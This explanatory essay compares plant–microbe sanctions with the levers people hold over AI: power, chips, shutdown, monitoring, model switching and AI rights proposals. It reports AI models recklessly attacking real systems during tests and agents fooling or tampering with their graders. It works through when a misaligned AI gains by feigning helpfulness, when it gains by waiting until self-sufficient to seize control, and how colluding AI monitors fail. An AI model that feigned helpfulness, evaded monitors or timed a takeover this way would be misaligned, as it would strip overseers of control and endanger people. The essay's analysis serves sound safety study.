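Breeders have more direct options. They can cross new soybean varieties with old ones to recover the ability to cope with bad bacteria, Tim Crews, an ecologist who wasn't involved in the soybean study, told Ledford. Denison's profile page at the University of Minnesota describes students screening soybean varieties for stricter sanctions. The students are trying to do more than restore what breeding removed, because soybeans don't consistently punish mediocre strains, and less beneficial strains occupy most nodules in the field. For peas, the aphid results suggest selecting plants that tend to keep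 each strain in its own nodule, where punishment continued during an attack.

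## What levers do people hold over an AI that depends on them?

Breeders can restore a soybean's control over its bacteria because people decide which soybeans to plant. People also decide which AI systems to run. They are roughly in the position of a host, because they supply the electricity, chips, repairs and permission the systems need and get useful work in return.

Two papers from November 2026 apply the theory of mutualism to this arrangement. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, cites the soybean experiments of Kiers and colleagues for the point that sanctions need leverage, the ability to withhold something the partner needs. Mohseni counts as a sanction any loss that people impose on an AI system that serves them badly, including when a developer retires it or a customer leaves it. Lo and Zhao ask when dependence on people would favour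 AI systems that help them. Combining the two papers gives this comparison:

| In biology | With AI |
|---|---|
| Host | People, including developers, customers, power companies and governments |
| Symbiont | A line of models that share a design or training method |
| Service | Useful work |
| What the host can withhold | Electricity, chips, repair and permission to run |
| Descendants | Copies that run in the next round of training and deployment |
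| Module | A task, a customer's account or a data centre that people can shut off separately |

The comparison is loose in one important way, because developers deliberately choose which models to copy and can change how they choose within weeks, while a legume population has to wait for useful mutations. Mohseni accepts that the way developers select models is closer to domestication than to natural selection.

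People's levers should still work best under the same conditions that help a host control its partners. People need to notice poor service, cut off the part responsible without harming the rest, manage without it, and have a better partner to turn to.

### Electricity, chips and repair

AI systems depend on people to build and run power stations, make chips and replace parts that fail. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) adds data, evaluation and legal permission to the list. They need a lot of electricity. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the computers in Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data centre, could draw 946 megawatts, not counting cooling.

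These needs differ in how quickly withholding them would take effect. A data centre without power stops at once, or when its backup supply runs out. A halt in chip production would mainly stop growth, because existing machines would run until they wore out. Stopping growth would still matter, because growth has been fast. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that pace, about half of the AI computing power ever sold is less than nine months old.

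Withholding electricity or chips is a poor way to single out a bad model. One data centre may run many models for many customers, and cutting its power stops them all, much as a fig tree that drops a fruit kills every larva inside. Withholding chips is no more selective, since the same chip can run a good model or a bad one.

A supplier also has little leverage if the buyer can go elsewhere. Suppose a year of electricity is worth 100 units to a data centre, and three power companies can each supply it for 40. If one demands 90, or refuses to serve a badly behaved model, another can take the sale, and competition pushes the price towards 40. Mohseni proves more generally that if several identical groups can supply what an AI needs, each gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the supply. Similarly, the vervet monkey that supplied food lost grooming to a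 second supplier.

So the leverage belongs to whoever controls something nobody else can supply, or to suppliers that act together. Mohseni points out that a small group controlling such a bottleneck might do well while everyone else does badly. People as a whole then benefit only if that group uses its leverage on their behalf.

People can target repair more easily. Copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers set during training) and often the same machines, so a single failure can stop them all. In Lo and Zhao's model, people then decide which copies to restore. If they favour copies that have helped them, helping works like insurance, because it uses up resources in normal times but improves the chances that a line of copies is restored after a failure.

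Suppose that AI can't repair itself, and that people always restore the helpful copies and never the others. The share of copies that help, in the line that grows fastest, is then

share that help = chance of a shared failure ÷ fraction of resources that helping uses

up to a maximum of 100%. With a 2% chance of failure in each round and helping that uses 10% of a copy's resources, only 20% of copies help. If people restore 95% of the helpful copies and 5% of the others, the share falls to about 15%. At 85% and 15%, it falls to zero. An AI that depends completely on people for repair may therefore give them little or no service.

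Rewards in normal times work much better in the same model. Suppose people give extra resources to 95% of the helpful copies and 5% of the others, with each reward equal to just over 11% of what a copy normally earns. Helping then raises a copy's expected reward by enough to cover the resources it uses to help, and the fastest-growing line is one in which every copy helps. Nobody knows the real values for AI, and Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

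### Stopping a model

Permission to run is the lever people can apply most precisely. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026), who runs Microsoft, argues that companies should treat AI models like powerful employees who might make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. He wants an authorised person to be able to pause or shut down a model at any point in a task. A single task is a small module, so stopping it need not disturb the model's other work.

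Some companies have also written down how they want their models to respond to such control. Microsoft AI drafted a *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. THE Journal reported that it requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task if the only alternative is to work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it is meant to guide model development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). OpenAI asks its models to stay faithful to human intent and oversight in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026.

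These documents describe what companies hope to train into their models, and training may not succeed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document. A host's sanctions don't depend on what its partner is like. A soybean controls the oxygen supply to its nodules, so it can reduce a nodule's oxygen whatever the bacteria inside are like. Nadella's proposal has the same advantage, because controls outside the model would limit what the model can reach and do.

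A sanction in the biological sense reduces the number of descendants a partner leaves. Stopping an AI model's task doesn't do this, because the weights survive and other copies keep running. People affect which kinds of model spread only when customers stop using the model, or when developers retire it or change how they train the next one.

Governments can withdraw permission on a much larger scale. The Stack's *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency, “hollowed out” firms* reports that the US forced Anthropic to cut off global access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two flagship models at the time. This is good evidence that people can still withdraw a leading model everywhere its developer controls access. But such an order is more like a plant dropping a whole fruit than starving one nodule, because it also takes the model away from customers it was serving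 well.

Stopping a model also deprives people of its work. Nadella recommends that no important outcome depend on a single model, which keeps this loss small. But the loss grows as people rely more on AI in general.

### Noticing poor service

A developer can only sanction behaviour it knows about. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests connected.

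Anthropic had reported three of the incidents in July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of model activity. That search missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident there, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Meanwhile, the UK AI Security Institute, an outside tester, had reported another incident from its own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

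Nothing in Anthropic's pre-release tests had indicated misbehaviour this severe. Its first explanation, in July, was also too generous to the models. It said they seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless in pursuing their tasks and tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real. In the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed.

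Screening the training data doesn't solve the problem either. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, meaning it acts against people's intentions.

The assessment also tested whether monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that can block an action in progress caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Monitors that search a model's written reasoning afterwards for sabotage or recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The first kind resembles a legume that responds to the nitrogen it receives, and the second resembles a host that responds to a sign of its partner's quality. A model's actions are better evidence of how well it serves people than its own account of them. However, Anthropic tested the monitors on misbehaviour it already knew about, so they may do worse on something new.

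The models in these incidents look more like defective partners than cheats. Anthropic found no sign that they had pursued goals beyond the assigned task or tried to avoid oversight, and nothing suggests that attacking outside systems helped them spread. Responding to defective models is still worthwhile, just as legumes benefit from responding to defective rhizobia.

How often would people need to catch a model that does gain by serving them badly? In Mohseni's model, an aligned line of models leaves some resources to people, while a misaligned line keeps everything. Lines grow in proportion to what they keep. The misaligned line fails to spread if

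chance of detection × share of its resources that people then remove > share that aligned models leave to people

This is the same rule as for a host and its symbionts, ds > c/(1 + c), in different terms. If aligned models leave 20% of their resources to people, and people take half the resources of any misaligned model they catch, people need to catch more than 40% of misaligned models.

The chance of detection may fall if AI models do the monitoring. Suppose people start by catching 80% of misaligned models, but a misaligned monitor never reports another misaligned model. In the same example, misaligned models die out while they make up less than half the population, because at least 40% of them still get caught, but they take over the population if their share is above half. The parasitic Cape honeybees spread after a similar failure of policing.

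Anthropic's use of Claude to review Claude's transcripts carries some of this risk, although the review did find the known incidents again. Mohseni recommends monitors from outside the population they watch. Nadella makes a similar point about opaque models checking other opaque models, and wants people to have evidence they can read without relying on the model's word.

### When penalties are too harsh

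Harsher punishment, which can make up for poor detection in a host, can backfire with AI if a model can avoid it by only appearing to help. Lo and Zhao compare several kinds of model under a penalty that reduces the number of copies people make of any model they judge unhelpful. Helping uses 10% of a model's resources, and pretending to help uses 15%. The evaluators misjudge one in ten of the models that don't pretend, while those that pretend always pass. The growth of each kind, where 1 means growth with no penalty and no resources spent on helping or pretending, is:

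| Penalty | Doesn't help | Helps | Only appears to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Models that help grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty isn't enough to make helping worthwhile. A stronger one falls too heavily on helpful models that the evaluators have misjudged, so those that pretend do better. (Lo and Zhao also include models that find a way to run outside people's control. With these numbers, they never grow fastest.)

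More accurate evaluation removes the upper limit on the penalty. If evaluators misjudge only one model in 20, helpful models grow at 0.855 even under the harshest penalty, slightly faster than models that pretend to help. Making pretence harder has a similar effect. If pretending uses 20% of a model's resources, helpful models grow faster at any penalty above 12%, even with the original error rate.

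The model assumes that pretending always works, though real evaluators may be able to prevent that. Still, Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 test at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

### Switching to another model

Customers have several good models to choose from. In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first, second and third. Google's model performed as well as Anthropic's as a coding agent, at about half the cost per task. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind. A customer is therefore a little like a reef fish with several cleaning stations in its range. The Stack reports that Nadella considers a company's ability to replace its main model an important test of its control.

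Open-weight models give people more choice but weaken another lever, the ability to withdraw a model. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer take it back, and anyone with suitable machines can keep it running.

Switching also discourages only the misbehaviour that customers notice and care about. A client fish feels the bite when a cleaner cheats, but a customer may not notice when an AI model harms someone else while doing its job, and may even be pleased with the result. Competition should therefore do more to improve speed, price and accuracy than to protect third parties.

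Finding out how a model behaves takes effort, too, and much of the benefit may go to others. A legume's sanctions pay for themselves, but a company that tests AI models carefully helps to reward the better ones, and its competitors can then use those models without testing anything. In Lo and Zhao's model, people who check AI behaviour do better than people who don't only if

benefit of helpful AI × share of it that only the checkers get > cost of checking

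If helpful AI is worth 20 units to each person and checking it uses up 5, the checkers must keep more than a quarter of the benefit to themselves. Even that may not be enough at first. Until enough people check, the AI does better by not helping, so the first checkers lose 5 units each and get nothing back.

Lo and Zhao treat checking as a habit that people inherit, which makes the problem look harder than it is. Unlike plants, people can share the burden of checking by relying on a common tester. One such tester is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic has also given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to its transcripts and staff to investigate the four incidents.

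Even with good information, a customer can switch to a better model only if one exists, and Anthropic's rivals have had trouble similar to its own. In the OpenAI test, about 700 of the agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A yucca has the same problem as the customer when moths have laid many eggs in every flower.

Developers can change how they train the next model as well as choose among existing ones. Anthropic has been removing training exercises that reward bad behaviour and adding others that teach good behaviour. It also recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation and gave the same task to two newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying this result to real situations, because the newer models acted harmfully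 only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

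## Does the threat of withdrawal work on a partner that can plan ahead?

An AI system that can recognise a simulation might also be able to judge whether it still needs people, and behave accordingly.

AI Impacts argues that a system with long-term goals would not kill everyone while it still needed people to keep it running. AI processors last about five to seven years, and each step in making new ones depends on a few companies whose engineers learn much of their craft by apprenticeship.

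An AI that killed these engineers might hope to learn their jobs afterwards, but it would be risking its future on skills it had never tested. If it practised first, people would probably notice, because making chips is much harder to hide than a deceptive motive. It could try to persuade or force the workers to help, but it would need large numbers of them in many countries.

*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. One is the ability to keep operating without human support, because it would still have to kill the survivors after society began to collapse.

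The argument is weaker for chips than for electricity. An AI that turned on people would need electricity immediately, but it wouldn't need new chips until its processors wore out, so it would only need good reason to expect that it could make them by then.

The argument also applies only to extermination. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for physical work. The AI systems would then have to keep many people alive, but they would not have to serve them well.

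### Waiting until the host is no longer needed

Sanctions change a population of bacteria by changing which strains leave descendants. No bacterium behaves better because it expects punishment.

Selection can still produce a partner that avoids punishment through timing, like the moths that lay their eggs once the yucca has nearly finished dropping flowers. An AI system that can plan could work out the same strategy and use it on its first attempt. Until it did, it would behave like a reliably helpful one, so developers who chose models by their behaviour would copy both kinds of system.

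Suppose a misaligned AI cares only about eventually taking control. It does better to wait if

chance of lasting until it is self-sufficient × chance of success then > chance of success now

An AI is self-sufficient if it could use its machines to keep running and replace its hardware without human labour. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of success if it acts now, a 90% chance once it is self-sufficient, and a 50% chance of lasting that long. Waiting gives it a 45% chance overall. If people made it more dependent and cut its present chance to 1%, it would have even more reason to wait, but its later chance would still be 90%. Dependence alone therefore delays the danger but doesn't remove it. The Existential Risk Observatory, replying to Vermeer, points out that an AI that had already escaped human control would be in no hurry.

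A delay is still valuable if people use it to find and correct the problem. If they have a 20% chance each year of detecting and replacing the system, it has about an 11% chance of lasting ten years and a 1% chance of lasting twenty. Its real chances are probably higher, because a system that fools its monitors in the first year may fool them the same way in the tenth.

Better detection can also make a system act sooner. If the AI in the example had only a 5% chance of lasting until it was self-sufficient, waiting would give it a 4.5% chance of success, slightly lower than if it acted now. People are safest if they can both catch such a system and keep its chance of succeeding now close to zero.

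They may not use the time well either. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Cotra, says AI companies plan to redirect resources to safety when AI starts to speed up their research. None has committed a particular share of its AI labour to safety, and competition could make the plan hard to follow.

### When could AI do without people?

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient population of AI systems might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, expects it to take much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Cotra, he gives a median estimate of 50 years, with less than a 10% chance of it happening within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance of it never happening.

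Cotra and Lee disagree partly about robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are held back mainly by their software, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough, because they lack the touch and fine control of a human hand and need too many repairs. Six years earlier, Lee had reported that small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere, and they still hadn't.

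Making enough robots would take time even if they worked well. Cotra understands that companies now make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, there would be about 10 million after ten years and 160 million after fourteen, provided none wore out. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. Ten years of doubling would therefore be enough only if each robot replaced several people or much of the work needed no humanoid robot.

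Chip-making raises a different problem because it depends on unwritten knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the chip factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, because doing so is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

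Recent progress supports Cotra more on software than on hardware. METR measures the length of task, in skilled human time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours by early 2026. In November 2026, METR reported up to 27 hours for public models. But these are mostly software tasks, so they are weak evidence about whether a robot could repair a power line.

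Self-driving cars give some support to both forecasts. Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week. But Fortune reported that in November 2026 the company paused driverless freeway rides across the US, for the second time that year, after several cars entered a construction closure.

People could lose their leverage well before AI stops needing them altogether. If AI needed only a thousand people, it would have to win over or coerce only those thousand, and nobody else's refusal would matter. Lee doubts that the number will fall that low before robots can do nearly everything. Even if AI directed every worker through an earpiece, Lee thinks it would still need tens of millions of people working in mines, in forests and on telephone poles around the world.

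*You are Underestimating The Likelihood* suggests watching for a fully automated data centre that could keep itself going without a global supply chain. That sign would help, but it may not look like a warning, because Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate their own work to make it faster and cheaper. People would then openly build the robots and factories a misaligned AI needs, so it might never have to practise in secret, as AI Impacts assumes it would. Cotra also expects a period when nobody can tell how replaceable the last human workers are.

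### Can people afford to withdraw?

A host that acts only to cut its losses will keep a poor partner if dropping it would leave the host worse off. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies similar reasoning to an AI that can either trade with people or steal from them. People punish a theft only if letting it pass would harm them more than punishing it would. The AI foresees their choice, so it trades if the threat of punishment is credible and steals otherwise.

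Suppose a model's misconduct does 10 units of harm to a company that would lose 4 by shutting it down. The company will shut it down, so the model has nothing to gain by misbehaving. If the company later reorganises its work around the model, it might lose 15 by shutting it down, and the threat stops working. Unlike a bacterium in its host, a model that can plan might be able to tell when the company has come to rely on it.

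Most companies don't seem to have reached the point where they can't work without AI. A quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In a McKinsey survey published in August 2026, only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit. Companies that use AI may also still be able to work without it.

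The companies that build AI rely on it more. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes AI systems that write code and, increasingly, write the tests and check the code, and concludes that they have automated a major part of AI research and development. If a company stopped using a model it distrusted, it would slow its own work, including work on a safer replacement, while its competitors carried on.

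"Gradual Disempowerment" extends this concern from AI systems to the institutions that use them. Economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human labour. A government that depends on taxpayers, officials and soldiers has to keep them reasonably willing to cooperate. If AI did their work, the government would need their cooperation less, and people could lose influence even if no AI attacked them.

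The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, goes further in *Takeover Not Required*. It predicts that people will hand over control of important systems "willingly and enthusiastically", and by default will miss any chance to take it back. This forecast concerns AI much more powerful than today's, and the figures on business use neither confirm it nor rule it out.

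### Would people withdraw together?

The shared-host problem also applies to people. Suppose ten companies use the same AI model. Each gains 5 units by using it, but each company's use does 1 unit of harm to each of the ten, including itself. If all ten use the model, each gains 5 and loses 10, so they would all do better if they all stopped. But a company that stops alone gives up 5 units and avoids only 1 unit of harm. Each company therefore keeps using the model, for the same reason that neither hypothetical strain of bacteria fixed nitrogen.

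A government can solve this problem within its borders by ordering every company to stop. Governments still face the same problem with each other, because a country that gives up a useful system may fall behind one that keeps it.

Some campaigners want a worldwide "kill switch", a set of linked procedures for shutting down every copy of a dangerous model. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) call this ambitious and possibly infeasible, but argue that a switch could deter an attack even if it worked only sometimes. They also suggest a system that would cripple advanced AI chip production in an emergency, because losing those chips would harm AI much more than people. MIRI is less hopeful, and considers coordinated drastic action, such as shutting down large parts of the power grid, a flawed answer.

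### Making cooperation pay

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think that threatening a misaligned AI with further punishment would do little to deter it. Under current law, AI systems are property, and owners have good reason to shut down or reprogram any system whose goals differ from theirs. A capable system that expects this has almost nothing to lose by resisting. People, in turn, have reason to strike first, although both sides would do better if neither attacked.

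One proposed answer is to give such systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, much as companies can. People and AI could then make many small trades that benefit both. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use for its own goals.

A simple version of their model has three rounds of trade, each worth 4 units to both sides. Either side can instead try to destroy the other at the start:

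| | People trade | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI trades | 12 each | AI gets 0, people get 10 |
| AI attacks | AI gets 10, people get 0 | 2 each |

Trading is the better choice for each side if it expects the other to trade, but attacking is better if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, before AI becomes dangerous, to show that people intend to trade. Peace also depends on both sides expecting trade to continue, because with only two rounds, trade would be worth 8 and a surprise attack would be worth more.

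Trade could continue even after AI became self-sufficient. Suppose an AI would need half an hour of computing to maintain a server, and could use that time for research worth 500 units. If a person would do the job for 300 units, the AI gains by hiring them, even if it could do the work better itself. This works if the AI is short of chips, which people don't need to live, but if it is short of energy, keeping people alive uses up what it needs most. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if people no longer have anything worth trading.

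They also accept that rights could make a conflict worse. An AI might trade peacefully, use its earnings to grow stronger and attack when it no longer needed people. They would therefore forbid AI from buying weapons or improving itself without human oversight, with severe penalties. They argue that rights would still reduce the danger overall, because the systems whose behavior rights would change would otherwise attack almost at once. That conclusion depends heavily on their model. If people could have controlled those systems without granting them rights, the extra wealth would only have made the systems more dangerous.

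Thompson gives another reason why even an AI too powerful to punish might show restraint. Suppose it could seize 100 units from people now, but only 10 a year after that, because they would have little reason to produce more. If it took 30 a year instead, it would have more in total by the fifth year. A patient AI would therefore leave people enough to keep working. Some researchers have proposed training AI to care only about the short term, to make it less likely to seek power. On this reasoning, that could backfire. But people would still be paying tribute to a patient AI, and the argument again holds only if the AI wants what they produce.

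Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* tries to do without that assumption. Even if people produced nothing and lived on income from land and shares, AI systems that also owned property would have reason to protect people's property. An AI that helped to rob people because they were useless would set a precedent for robbing it once newer systems had overtaken it.

In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that AI systems could stop respecting the property of those who produce nothing and keep respecting everyone else's. Assadi replies that every system could expect to become useless one day, and so would have reason to fear the precedent. Filan doubts this, because it may be much easier to upgrade an AI than a person. If AI systems expected upgrades to keep them useful, they would have less reason to fear the precedent.

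Other critics, including the leading AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, worry that giving AIs rights would mean "we're not allowed to shut them down" (quoted in Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship, *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose*). Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, answer that US law already lets governments restrict people's liberty to protect the public, for example through quarantine. They argue that a government could suspend a dangerous AI and store its weights and current state, with regular reviews, even if the AI had a right to go on existing, but that permanent deletion would be much harder to justify.

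How much leverage people kept would depend on which rights they granted. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AI systems permanent ownership of their weights and of the computing resources they need to exist. A host that did this would have given its partner what it could otherwise withhold, and would have to rely on the partner's interest in keeping the agreement, which *Against Coercion* expects to last partly because AI systems would want protection from one another.
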